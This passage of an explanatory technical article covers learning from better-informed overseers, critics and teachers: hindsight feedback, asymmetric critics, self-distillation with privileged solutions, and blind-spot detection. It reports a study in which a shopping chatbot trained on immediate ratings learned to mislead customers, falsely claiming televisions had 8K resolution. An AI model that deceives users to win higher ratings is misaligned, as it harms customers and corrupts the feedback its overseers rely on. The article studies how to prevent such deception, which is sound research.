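An overseer can see everything the agent sees and still be badly calibrated. Suppose the car's overseer can't see ambulances and thinks they are present in 2% of these scenes instead of 10%. They score continuing to drive at 0.78, slowing down at 0.57 and pulling over at 0.02, so the car learns to keep driving, even though the true score for that is −0.1. The thresholds for the overseer's belief are the same as for the true frequency. The car learns to keep driving if the belief is below about 4.3% and to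 slow down if it is between about 4.3% and 23%. The true 10% is in the second range, so rough calibration is enough here.

The overseer who sees the road gives scores that are right on average, and that average doesn't depend on any belief about how common ambulances are. After about 20 scores for each action, this overseer estimates the difference between driving on and slowing down with a lower mean squared error than the overseer who believes 2%. Establishing the ranking takes 150. A developer who judged overseers by their consistency would still prefer the one who believes 2%, because that overseer always gives the same action the same score in these scenes.

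Partial information may correct only part of the mistake. Suppose the same overseer can also see whether the traffic ahead moves aside and interprets this correctly, but still starts from a 2% chance of an ambulance. They put the chance at 25% when the traffic moves aside and 0.4% when it doesn't. Over all scenes, their estimate averages 3.5%, closer to the true 10% but still low enough to teach the car to keep driving.

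### Judging after the outcome is known

Sometimes what the agent says misleads the overseer. A shopping assistant that exaggerates a product's features may get a high rating at the end of the conversation, before the customer has used the product. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this *foresight* feedback because it depends on the customer's prediction of the outcome. It proposes collecting *hindsight* feedback instead, after showing the evaluator what happened.

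Waiting for real outcomes can be slow or harmful, so their method simulates them. A language model plays the customer, decides what to buy, learns whether the product meets its requirement, and then judges the conversation. The simulator can make mistakes about the world, but the assistant can't influence those mistakes through what it tells the customer, so it has no incentive to mislead.

In the main test, a chatbot could see a table describing three products, while the customer had to ask about them. The customer's utility was −1 for buying a product that didn't meet their requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product. When Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while true utility fell below zero. The model learned to claim, for example, that televisions had 8K resolution when they did not. With hindsight feedback,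 satisfaction and utility both rose.

They then tested versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people in an online study of ten shopping scenarios.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

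The ratings given before the outcome are almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the more honest model. However, the shopping scenarios suit hindsight well, because the chatbot could usually see whether a product met the requirement and the evaluator later learned this from the outcome.

Outcomes that depend on luck, by contrast, add noise to scores without revealing anything the agent could have used. In comparisons, they can also reverse the ranking, as the hidden ambulance did.

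### Giving the extra information to a critic

A developer can also use hidden features in training without changing the overseer's feedback. Many reinforcement-learning methods train the policy, or *actor*, alongside a *critic*, a second network that predicts the return. They then credit each action with its *advantage*, the return minus the critic's prediction. Developers use the critic only during training, so it can receive information that the agent will lack in operation.

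Suppose the car is at the start of training and tries each action a third of the time, while the overseer sees the road. A critic with the car's view always predicts the overall average, 0.15. A critic that sees the ambulance predicts 0.53 when the road is clear and −3.33 when an ambulance is there. With either critic, each action's average advantage differs from its true expected value by the same constant, so the ranking of the actions doesn't change.

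| Action | Average advantage | Variance, critic has the car's view | Variance, critic sees the ambulance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Keep driving | −0.25 | 10.89 | 4.58 |
| Slow down | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Pull over | −0.05 | 0.09 | 2.13 |
| Mean | 0 | 3.74 | 2.39 |

The mean variance falls by 1.35, which is the variance of the better-informed critic's predictions, 0.1 × 0.9 × 3.87². If the critics are accurate and each action is weighted by how often the agent takes it, a better-informed critic never raises this mean, but it can raise the variance for a single action. By the two-standard-error rule, the car now needs about 70 scores per action instead of 150 to learn that slowing down beats driving on, but about 90 instead of 11 to learn that slowing down beats pulling over. Such a critic helps most when the hidden feature affects all actions alike. In the earlier rain example, a critic that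 could see the rain would remove all the noise.

### Critics for agents with memory

In longer tasks, a critic that sees only the state can mislead an agent that has memory. In *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Baisero and Amato (2021) give the example of Heaven-Hell, a task where the agent must choose the right branch at a fork and can find out which it is by first visiting a priest. The state at the fork doesn't record whether the agent has visited the priest, so a critic that sees only the state predicts the same return either way and gives the agent no credit for finding out.

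They prove that the value of a state is generally not even well defined for such an agent, because its next action depends on its history. Their remedy is to give the critic both the history h and the state s. By the tower property, averaging its values over the states that could lie behind a history gives the correct value for that history:

V(h) = E[V(h, s) | h]

Baisero and Amato compared critics on eight navigation tasks that required searching or remembering, with 20 runs for each method. In the two versions of Heaven-Hell, agents succeeded only when trained with the critic that used both the state and the history. Training with the state-only critic was competitive in one of the eight tasks, but in the others it failed, produced a worse policy or became unstable. In three tasks, the critic with both inputs did no better than an ordinary one that used the history alone.

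Extra information can also add noise when the critic's prediction stands in for future rewards, because the prediction varies with a state the agent can't identify. This noise shrinks as the agent's history reveals more about the state, and disappears once the history identifies the state completely.

A critic that sees the state can also prevent the errors of one-step learning under aliasing. In Whitehead and Ballard's corridor, it would store separate values for the two states that look the same to the agent, so the false peak would never form. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) makes this precise by deriving upper limits on the learning error after a finite number of updates. For an ordinary critic, the limit includes a term that grows with the difference between what the agent's full history reveals about the state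 and what its memory retains. This term disappears when the critic sees the state as well as the agent's memory.

The result assumes linear critics and a fixed rule for updating the memory. Lambrechts and colleagues also note that another error term may grow, because the policy has to fit advantages that depend on a state it can't see. They bound the average error and leave its variance for future work. According to *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026), later research extends the method to critics that receive only part of the state, but there is still no detailed theory of why hidden information helps when an agent learns a predictive model of the world.

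Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*, prove that the critic can use the state and the agent's own memory in place of the whole history, because the agent's future actions depend on its past only through that memory. In their simulation, a drone with a camera had ten seconds to get within 20 cm of another drone. Training was faster with this critic than with one that had to learn its own summary of the history.

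The advantage over a state-only critic was slight and appeared in the arena where a wall could hide the target. Together with the navigation results, this suggests that a state-only critic does the most harm when the agent has to search for information and remember it.

### When the agent can infer the feature from memory

Memory also affects how much the overseer should know. Suppose the traffic moved aside a few seconds ago and looks normal now. A car with memory can still use the earlier movement, so that movement counts as part of what the agent observes. An overseer who looks only at the current scene lacks this information, and the assumption behind the derivation fails.

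Even if this overseer is calibrated for the current scene, their scores ignore what happened earlier, so the car learns to slow down every time. An overseer who sees the ambulance gives scores that depend on whether it is there. Some of the variation that looked like irresolvable noise correlates with how the traffic moved earlier, so the car can learn to use that clue, which raises its average from 0.44 to about 0.74.

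The same is true if a developer later adds a siren detector to the car. The informed overseer's recorded scores would still be useful if the developer could match them with the new sensor's readings. Scores based on the old view would have averaged out the difference the detector reveals.

### Conditions for helpful, neutral and harmful information

| Situation | Average feedback | Noise | Effect on training |
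|---|---|---|---|
| The agent observes, remembers or can infer the fact, and the overseer's scores ignore it | Becomes more accurate | May rise | Helpful |
| The overseer misjudges how common a hidden feature is, and now sees it | Becomes correct | Rises | Helpful with enough scores |
| Only the critic receives the fact, along with the agent's memory | Unchanged | Usually falls | Helpful, mainly for speed |
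| The fact doesn't change any expected payoff | Unchanged | Unchanged | Neutral |
| A calibrated overseer who already sees all that the agent sees gives scores | Unchanged | Rises or stays the same | Slower, but with the same best policy |
| The same overseer gives comparisons or demonstrations, and the fact changes which action is best | May favour the wrong action | Often rises | Harmful, even with unlimited data |

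A developer often won't know whether an overseer is calibrated or what an agent can infer from its memory. When the overseer gives scores, telling them too little can teach the agent the wrong action no matter how much data there is, whereas the only harm in telling them too much is that the agent needs more data. Telling the overseer more is therefore safer if new scenes are easy to score. For demonstrations and simple comparisons, it is usually safer to give the overseer the agent's view, including what the agent remembers, and to tell them how often the hidden features occur.

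## Evidence from language models with better-informed teachers

Since early 2026, researchers have been training language models with a teacher that has seen the solution to a problem and a student that has not. Robert and Qader's review of the results in mathematics, *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), reports that more than 200 works had taken up the idea by August 2026.

### One model as student and teacher

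The method, *on-policy self-distillation*, uses the same language model in both roles. A training step goes roughly as follows:

1. The student receives a problem and writes an attempt one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, receives the problem, a worked solution and the student's attempt. It writes nothing itself. At each position in the attempt, it gives a probability for every token that could come next.
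3. The training program measures how far the student's probabilities differ from the teacher's at each position, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and averages the result over the attempt.
4. The program adjusts the student to reduce this average and leaves the teacher unchanged.

Suppose the student, halfway through an attempt, gives "Wait" a 30% chance of being the next token, while the teacher, which has the solution, gives it 5%. The update pushes "Wait" down in proportion to the difference, 0.25, and pushes up the tokens that the teacher favours more than the student does. "On-policy" means that training covers the situations that the student's own attempts lead to, as corrections do.

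Self-distillation gives the student feedback on every token, rather than one right-or-wrong score for a whole attempt, and it doesn't need a larger model as teacher. It can also take very little compute. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, trained Qwen3-1.7B for 50 steps and raised its accuracy on competition mathematics from 34.0% to 38.0% with less than one hour of processor time. GRPO, which learns from right-or-wrong scores, reached 37.1% and needed 114 hours. But with the larger Qwen3-8B, self-distillation lowered accuracy from 64.1% to 60.8%. In another test, on a model that had just learned from mathematics demonstrations, accuracy fell from 34.7% to 2.0%.

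Here the solution is the hidden feature, and the student observes only the problem and the text so far. Like the copying car, the student can learn the teacher's average behaviour but not the part that depends on the solution.

### Answers written with the solution in view

The lighthouse teacher walked straight to the goal and never showed the student how to search. A language model that can see the solution writes in much the same way. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 problems it could solve only some of the time. They varied what the model saw besides each problem and counted how often it used ten words that often signal uncertainty, such as "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "check".

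| What the model sees besides the problem | Score | Tokens per response | Uncertainty words per response |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| The solution without its reasoning trace | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer it wrote earlier with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution, including the reasoning trace | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Shorter responses explain only part of the drop in uncertainty words, which also fell from about 14 to 5 per 1,000 tokens.

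Kim and colleagues then trained the model on 800 correct answers written with the full solution in view, and separately on 800 correct answers written without it. Both times, it learned by ordinary imitation of finished text rather than by the token-by-token method. The table gives accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems. AIME24 and AIME25 are the 2024 and 2025 questions from a demanding American competition.

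| Training | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH500 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 54.8% | 37.9% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| Answers written without the solution | 51.0% | 40.0% | 87.7% | 90.9% |
| Answers written with the solution in view | 20.2% | 12.7% | 57.0% | 65.5% |

Every training answer was correct, so the damage came from how the model had reached those answers. The student learned to write as if it had a solution to follow, but it had none at test time.

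The two sets of answers also differed in length, at about 2,000 and 12,000 tokens, so this comparison can't show that the missing uncertainty words did the harm. Kim and colleagues tested this more directly by training the model with GRPO while penalising each of the ten words wherever it appeared, even in correct answers. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than under self-distillation, so the penalty alone was enough to cause some of the damage. It may have done so by cutting short the checking that follows a word like "wait", rather than by removing the word itself.

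Training token by token on the student's own attempts also hurt performance. When the teacher saw the full solution, AIME24 accuracy fell by about 40% in relative terms, while GRPO raised it slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%. The drop was smaller when the teacher saw the solution without its reasoning trace.

In chemistry, the same method shortened responses and improved results faster than GRPO. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the tasks are. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six types, and the test questions are of the same types. The mathematics set has about 14,000 distinct problems, and the test problems are different from those used in training. A student trained repeatedly on the same few types of question can learn a direct way to solve each type, with little need to search.

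To check this, the researchers varied the number of mathematics problems in training from 1 to 512. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly reached high scores on the training problems, and its responses were much shorter. At 512, it began to fall behind GRPO. On unfamiliar problems, performance fell most for the students trained on the fewest problems. A developer who tested only on familiar types of question would see a faster and more concise model but miss its decline on unfamiliar ones.

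### Models that reason at length

The damage could have come from distillation in general rather than from the teacher's extra information. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, separated these two explanations by training Qwen3-1.7B with different teachers. The table shows the model's average accuracy on three competitions.

| Teacher | Does the teacher see the solution? | Student's accuracy |
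|---|---|---:|
| None | – | 37.2% |
| Larger model, Qwen3-8B | No | 39.2% |
| Larger model, Qwen3-8B | Yes | 35.0% |
| Copy of the student | Yes | 30.8% |

The larger teacher helped the student when given only the problem and harmed it when also given the solution. All five *thinking models* tested, which write out long reasoning before they answer, lost 0.8 to 6.4 percentage points of accuracy under self-distillation with full solutions.

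The loss appeared mainly when the student models could write at length. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, they did as well as they had before training, or better. With 32,000 or more, they matched the original models or fell behind, because they no longer used the extra tokens to search. The teacher had the solution, so it could write short answers and keep its high success rate, but the students learned to write short answers more reliably than they learned to succeed.

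Kaur and colleagues also looked for *forks*, positions where even the most likely next token has a probability below 25%, so the reasoning could go several ways. Showing the teacher the full solution cut the median share of positions that were forks in a thinking model's attempts from about 8.3% to 3.5%. For a model that answers without long reasoning, the share stayed near 6%. The larger teacher encouraged words like "wait" when it saw only the problem, but discouraged them when it saw the solution.

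### Where the teacher's knowledge makes a difference

In September 2026, Hossain and colleagues measured where the solution helps the teacher. They cut off students' attempts at points between 10% and 90% of the way through and let the model continue from there with different kinds of extra information. The table shows how often it reached the right answer.

| Extra information | Failed attempts, 1.7B model | Failed attempts, 4B model | Correct attempts, 1.7B model | Correct attempts, 4B model |
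|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 37% | 50% | 95% | 97% |
| Full solution | 77% | 67% | 99% | 99% |
| Final answer only | 61% | 59% | 98% | 98% |
| Solution to another problem | 32% | 37% | 91% | 93% |

The solution added little on attempts that were going to succeed anyway, but it let the teacher do much better than the student on attempts that had failed. The student would never have the solution, and most of the training was on these failed attempts. At 1.7 billion parameters, only 28% of the student's attempts reached a correct answer, and 62% hit the length limit before giving any answer.

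The teacher's advantage on failed attempts shrank from 40 points to 17 as the model grew from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. The average accuracy gain from self-distillation also shrank, from 3.05 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 1.98 at 4 billion and 0.14 at 8 billion.

Their remedy, OASIS, trains only on attempts that succeed. The student makes eight attempts at each problem, and a program checks the final answers. The method keeps the shortest correct attempt and drops the problem if no attempt is correct. The teacher then scores the kept attempt while seeing another of the student's attempts, usually a failed one, instead of a written solution. Average accuracy rose by 3.64, 3.84 and 3.19 points at the three sizes, so the gain no longer faded.

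Short training runs may explain part of the fading. When ordinary self-distillation used four times as many problems, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 64.8%, about 2 points above its starting accuracy, compared with 65.8% for OASIS. At 4 billion parameters, the two methods reached 63.6% and 63.7%. OASIS needed no written solutions and trained on a quarter as many problems, but the student wrote four times as many attempts. The main results also come from single training runs.

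The program caps how much any one token can add to the divergence, which may hold back both methods. Hossain and colleagues show that a capped term no longer pushes its token's score up. If the teacher gives a token a much higher probability than the student does, the remaining terms in the loss then lower that token's score instead of raising it. The cap affected about 30% of positions.

Other evidence conflicts with the case for training only on successes. Robert and Qader describe a study by Armandpour and colleagues that compared each update with an ideal one. It found that distillation helps mainly on failed attempts, and that the teacher added little but noise on successful ones. That study measured the direction of individual updates, while Hossain and colleagues measured accuracy after training, so both findings may be true. Failed attempts leave more to improve, but they are also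 where the teacher relies most on information the student can't see.

A teacher can rescue a failed attempt without being able to find the mistake in it. Qiu and Agarwal (2026) tested this in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, using 200 pairs of unfinished attempts for each of three model sizes. Each pair came from a single attempt, cut off once before the first error and once after it. With the solution in view, the teacher recognised only 13% to 26% of the faulty versions, and it judged both versions correctly in at most 13% of pairs. These figures are somewhat low because unreadable replies counted as wrong, and they measure the teacher's stated verdicts, not the probabilities used in training. But the same models, also with the solution in view, recovered from errors 74% to 89% of the time. They seem to have solved the problem again from the solution instead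 of finding the student's error.

### A perfect teacher that changes nothing

Feng, Feng and Chen (August 2026) proved in *PAST* that a teacher can succeed every time and still teach the student nothing. In their example, the student writes a string of T bits and succeeds only if all the bits are the same. The untrained student chooses each bit by coin flip, so it succeeds with probability 2 / 2^T, or about 0.2% for ten bits.

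The teacher sees the student's finished attempt, including the last bit, and writes that bit at every position, so its own strings always succeed. But the student has to predict the teacher's choice from the bits so far, which carry no information about the last one. Averaged over attempts, the teacher writes 0 and 1 with equal probability at every position. The student already does the same, so training leaves it unchanged, and its mismatch with the teacher stays at log 2, or 0.69 nats, per bit.

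The student could succeed at this task every time, using only what it can see, by writing any first bit and then repeating it. The error is correctable in the sense used for the car, but this teacher can't correct it. Right-or-wrong scores could correct it, although with ten bits the student would succeed by chance only about once in 512 attempts.

Feng and colleagues also give a condition under which the student does improve. The teacher's changes, averaged over all the situations that could have produced the student's observation, must raise the chance of success when the student itself continues from there. A high success rate for the teacher doesn't guarantee this.

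Their method tries to meet the condition by training the teacher first. The teacher sees the solution and the student's finished attempt. On correct attempts, it learns to keep to the student's probabilities. On failed ones, it learns to find continuations that succeed, with a penalty for straying far from what the student would write. RAIL similarly restricted the teacher to behaviour that the student could follow.

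With Qwen3-1.7B, average accuracy over three competitions rose from 38.6% to 48.4%, compared with 42.8% for ordinary self-distillation. Showing the teacher the finished attempt without training the teacher added 0.6 points to the ordinary method, and training the teacher without showing it the attempt added 0.1, so the gain depended on doing both. The result may not carry over to larger models. In a single run at 4 billion parameters, the method raised the average by 0.8 points and lowered accuracy on one of the three competitions.

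### How much of the gain comes from the solution

Hossain and colleagues found that ordinary self-distillation raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B by about 3 points, while Kaur and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy by 6.4 points. The main difference between the experiments is probably how the student wrote its attempts. Qwen3 models can answer with a long block of reasoning (thinking mode) or without one. In the original version of the method, the student answers without thinking mode and the teacher scores with it, so the teacher has both the solution and thinking mode as advantages. Kaur and colleagues switched thinking mode on for the student as well.

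In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) varied the student's attempts while keeping the teacher, the solutions and the test the same. Training on short, direct attempts improved the student, while training on long attempts with thinking made it worse, in both Qwen3-1.7B and a model from another family. The loss covered only the first 1,024 tokens of each attempt, and so only the opening of the long ones, but extending it to 4,096 tokens brought no clear improvement.

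If the thinking mode is itself an advantage, a teacher without the solution should also help, and it does. Li and colleagues found that accuracy, averaged over three sizes of Qwen3, rose from 53.5% to 56.2% when the teacher had the solution and to 55.4% when it didn't. Qiu and Agarwal tested students with thinking switched off and found that the solution was a drawback. Students whose teachers had seen only the problem did better by 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 points at 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, although the smallest difference is within the uncertainty. Qiu and Agarwal call the effect *reasoning arbitrage* because the model's thinking mode improves its direct mode.

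These controls show that a developer can't credit a student's improvement to the hidden solution, even in the early successes, unless they have also run the same training without it.

Experiments by Zhang and colleagues also complicate the account based on uncertainty words. Teachers given a solution discouraged words like "wait" in both direct and thinking attempts, but only training on the thinking attempts did harm. When the researchers removed these words from the loss during training on direct attempts, the student used them about as often as before, and its accuracy didn't rise. The penalty test by Kim and colleagues shows that suppressing such words can lower accuracy, but not that suppression explains most of the damage in ordinary self-distillation.

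### Answers, solutions, hints and critiques

Developers can also choose what to show the teacher. For each of 5,319 problems, Zhang and colleagues prepared six kinds of extra information that all end in the same answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on direct attempts with each kind and tested it on new problems from the same collection.

| What the teacher sees besides the problem | Average length in tokens | Student's gain in points |
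|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 0 | 1.80 |
| The answer to another problem | 13 | 1.67 |
| The answer | 13 | 2.41 |
| The answer and the main idea | 76 | 2.15 |
| The answer and the key steps | 284 | 2.80 |
| The answer and a polished solution | 526 | 3.10 |
| The answer and a summary of the reasoning | 841 | 2.54 |
| The answer and the complete reasoning | 4,916 | 2.38 |

Giving the teacher more information didn't bring steadily larger gains. The polished solution did best, but its 1.3-point lead over no information is not statistically reliable after correcting for the number of comparisons. The content still mattered somewhat, since the student's accuracy was about 2 points lower when the teacher saw a polished solution or a list of key steps for a different problem instead of the right one.

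Studies disagree about the effect of giving the teacher only the answer. Kaur and colleagues found that this did less harm than giving it a full solution and left the student close to its original accuracy. Li and colleagues found that it was the worst option. Averaged over five models and attempts of up to 1,024 tokens, the answer alone lowered accuracy by 5.0 points, compared with 1.0 for a full solution and 1.0 for the solution to an unrelated problem. The two groups used different mixes of models and different length limits, and their results don't show why they disagree.

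Li and colleagues also gave the teacher wrong answers, which worked about as well as correct ones. Qwen3-1.7B reached 39.9% with correct answers and 42.2% and 40.8% with two kinds of wrong ones. If the student had learned what the answers conveyed, the wrong ones should have lowered its score. The teacher's probabilities seem to depend on the whole prompt, including whether it contains an answer, and not only on what the answer says.

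Robert and Qader report a comparison by Yu and colleagues in which giving the teacher hints appeared to work better than giving it answers. A strong model taught a weaker one, which scored 63.0 on a general-knowledge test when the teacher had no extra information, 59.5 when the teacher saw the final answer, and 71.3 when the teacher saw step-by-step hints that left the calculations undone. Because the teacher was also the stronger model, the result may not hold for a model that teaches itself.

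A critique is more specific to the student's attempt than a reference solution is. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) uses a separate critic model to compare the attempt with the reference solution and label each step correct or incorrect. If the final answer is wrong, the critic replaces the incorrect claim "in the student's style" and continues from there with the same notation and level of detail. If the reasoning is right, the critic must follow it, even if the reference solution uses a different method. The teacher then sees this critique instead of the reference solution.

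According to Robert and Qader, students trained this way scored 5.27 points higher than students whose teacher saw the reference solution, and 16.11 points higher than students trained with GRPO. The reference solution changed the teacher's probabilities throughout the attempt, including at correct steps, while the critique changed them mainly where the student had gone wrong. The critic thus supplies the location of the mistake, which the teachers tested by Qiu and Agarwal lacked. Using a critic also adds a second model to the training, so some of the gain may come from the critic's own ability.

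For code, the extra information can come from running the program. A method called SDPO shows the teacher the error messages that the student's attempt produced. Robert and Qader report that a model trained with SDPO solved 48.8% of problems on a coding benchmark, compared with 41.2% for one trained with GRPO.

Robert and Qader conclude from such results that privileged information helps only if the student could reconstruct it when it has to act. Hints and critiques meet this condition better than bare answers do, because a student can learn to plan or to check a step. But Robert and Qader describe their ranking of the kinds of information as only partly supported, and no experiment has yet compared all the kinds on the same models and tests. Such a comparison would also need a teacher that sees only the problem, because much of the gain appears without any extra information.

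### Facts the model does not know

Kim and colleagues warn that training a model not to express uncertainty may lead it to give wrong answers with unwarranted confidence. The same danger arises in a more ordinary setting, where the people who write or grade answers often know facts that the model doesn't, such as where a minor poet was born.

Suppose a model's best guess is right for 60% of such questions. A right answer is worth 1, a wrong one −3, and "I don't know" 0. The numbers are invented, but the structure is that of the ambulance example, with "I don't know" in the place of slowing down. Guessing is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model should say that it doesn't know. Whether it learns to do so depends on the feedback from an overseer who knows every birthplace:

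| Feedback | What the overseer does | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Always names the right town | To name a town |
| Comparisons | Prefers the guess when it is right, 60% of the time | To name a town |
| Right-or-wrong scores | Gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else | To name a town |
| Scores with the true payoffs | Gives 1, −3 or 0 | To say that it doesn't know |

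John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk at Berkeley that when people write demonstrations containing facts the model lacks, the model learns to make claims it has no basis for. People could write "I don't know" instead, but they would have to know which facts the model lacks.

The model can memorise the facts it trains on, because each question names a different poet, but only the habit of answering carries over to new questions. In 2024, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues found that models learn new facts slowly in this kind of training and make up more answers as they learn them. Katie Kang and colleagues found in the same year that a model's answers to unfamiliar questions resemble the answers given to unfamiliar questions in its training data. If those training answers admit ignorance, the model's new answers tend to do so too.

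An overseer can score answers without knowing what the model knows. If a wrong answer loses c points and a right one earns 1, guessing has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds c / (1 + c). With c = 3, the threshold is 75%. In 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed that tests state a threshold t in the question and deduct t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. They argued that most tests reward guessing because they give no credit for admitting ignorance. The remedy works only as well as the model can judge its own chance of being right, and a training method that shrinks rare large penalties could undo it.

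### Unavailable or only unused

A student can't work out two poets' birthplaces from their names, but the solution to a mathematics problem follows from the problem. Hossain and colleagues note that a capable enough student could in principle infer it. The solution is therefore not strictly a hidden feature, because two problems with different solutions also look different to the student. However, the effect on copying is the same if the student can't yet find the solution.

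The informed teacher's shrinking advantage fits this view. The 4-billion-parameter model recovered from half of its failed attempts without help, compared with 37% for the smaller one, so the solution added less to what it could work out alone.

One practical way to test whether a model has an ability is to let it try many times. If it sometimes succeeds, the ability is there and training may make it more reliable. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the gains were largest on problems that the model had never solved in four direct attempts. But with thinking switched on, the model solved these problems 62% of the time before training, so training apparently helped it make better use of an ability it already had.

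To find problems the model couldn't solve, Qiu and Agarwal chose ones it had failed 12 times in a row. On new attempts without help, it solved between 0% and 3% of them, depending on its size. When it could see the solution, it solved 41% to 64%. Self-distillation raised the success rate on problems the model could already sometimes solve without help, but it remained unreliable on those the model had never solved that way. A run of failures doesn't prove that the model can't solve a problem, since a rare success may take hundreds of attempts to appear.

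A student may not use the right response later even if it was available in training. Qiu and Agarwal also trained students on verified corrections. The students learned to predict these corrections, but none became better at recovering from errors when writing freely.

A developer can test whether a model has stored a fact, such as a poet's birthplace, by asking for it in several wordings. If the model answers correctly even once, it has stored the fact, and feedback could teach it to produce the fact more consistently. If it fails every time, a search tool would help more than further feedback, because the tool adds the missing fact to what the model observes.

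## Finding blind spots and asking for help

A search tool helps a model only if the model searches when it lacks a fact. The car in the ambulance example has a harder version of this problem, because scenes in which it needs help look the same to it as scenes in which it doesn't. An overseer can't teach the car to pull over only for ambulances, but can show it which observations are risky, so that it asks for help when it gets one.

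Ramakrishnan and colleagues worked out this idea in the study that introduced the ambulance example. They recommend leaving an agent's policy alone when the agent can't distinguish situations that need different actions, and using the feedback to train a second model to predict where the policy fails. If the car instead changed its policy after every complaint, a few complaints about ambulances might teach it to stop on clear roads.

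### What counts as a blind spot

Let A(s, a) be 1 if the overseer finds action a unacceptable in state s, and 0 otherwise. For a policy π that picks one action per observation, the observation o is a *blind spot* if

A(s, π(o)) = 1 for at least one state s with f(s) = o

Whether an observation is a blind spot depends on the policy. In the ambulance example, a car that always drives on has a blind spot. Always pulling over would remove it if the overseer allowed a margin of 1, but no policy would remove it if the margin were 0.5. A blind-spot detector therefore also flags errors that ordinary feedback could correct, and the developer still has to check whether the states that produce the observation share an acceptable action.

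A single bad label proves that an observation is a blind spot, if the overseer judges the agent's own action and makes no mistakes. No number of good labels can rule one out. If 10% of scenes contain an ambulance, the chance that 20 labels for "keep driving" are all good is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. It takes 29 labels to bring this chance below 5%, and about 3,000 if only one scene in 1,000 contains an ambulance. Majority voting doesn't help here, since 18 good labels and 2 bad ones would still mark the observation as safe.

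### From noisy labels to a warning

Ramakrishnan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of noise in the labels. *State representation noise* comes from aliasing, which gives blind spots many good labels. *Action mismatch noise* arises when the agent only watches the overseer act and counts every difference from its own choice as a bad label. Because two different actions can both be acceptable, this gives safe observations bad labels.

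The researchers combine the labels using the Dawid–Skene algorithm, a 1979 method for estimating how often observers err. It starts with a guess about which observations are blind spots, estimates how often blind spots and safe observations get each label, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the results settle. If the overseer judges the agent's actions directly, the researchers set the rate of bad labels for safe observations to zero.

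For example, suppose a fifth of all observations are blind spots, and 10% of the labels at a blind spot are bad. After five good labels and no bad ones, the chance that an observation is a blind spot is 0.2 × 0.9⁵ / (0.2 × 0.9⁵ + 0.8), or about 13%. After 20 good labels, it is about 3%.

The algorithm assumes the same rate of bad labels at every blind spot, so it can miss blind spots where bad labels are rarer. If the typical rate is 30%, ten good labels look like strong evidence of safety, because a typical blind spot would produce them only 3% of the time. But the ambulance observation would produce them 35% of the time.

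The last step is to train a classifier on the features the agent can see, so that it can flag observations nobody has labelled. The classifier is a *random forest*, which combines many decision trees. Because blind spots are rare, a classifier that labelled everything safe would usually be right, so the researchers repeat the blind-spot examples until both classes are equally common. They also hold back 30% of the data to set the alarm threshold, so that the classifier flags about as many observations as there are blind spots in the training data.

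### Catcher and FlappyBird

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on two simple games. In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. It learned in a version where all the fruit was good. In the test version, some of the fruit on the right-hand side is bad, and the agent loses 100 points for being directly under a bad fruit. In FlappyBird, the agent steers a bird through gaps between pipes. It should fly high as it approaches steel pipes and low as it approaches copper pipes near the ground, and it loses 100 points if it flies high toward those copper pipes. The agent can't see the type of fruit or the material of the pipes.

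A program played the overseer, either strict (accepting only the best action) or lenient. The table gives the classifier's *F1 score* in Catcher. This score combines the share of blind spots the classifier finds with the share of its warnings that are right, and a perfect classifier scores 1. The table labels observations "seen" if they appeared in the feedback and "new" if they did not.

| Source of labels | Strict, seen | Strict, new | Lenient, seen | Lenient, new |
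|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random scenes, overseer judges the agent's action | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.825 | 0.700 |
| Random scenes, agent notes differences | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.837 | 0.833 |
| Demonstrations, overseer judges the differences | 0.476 | 0.453 | 0.084 | 0.152 |
| Demonstrations, agent notes differences | 0.487 | 0.477 | 0.209 | 0.274 |
| Corrections | 0.478 | 0.461 | 0.636 | 0.520 |

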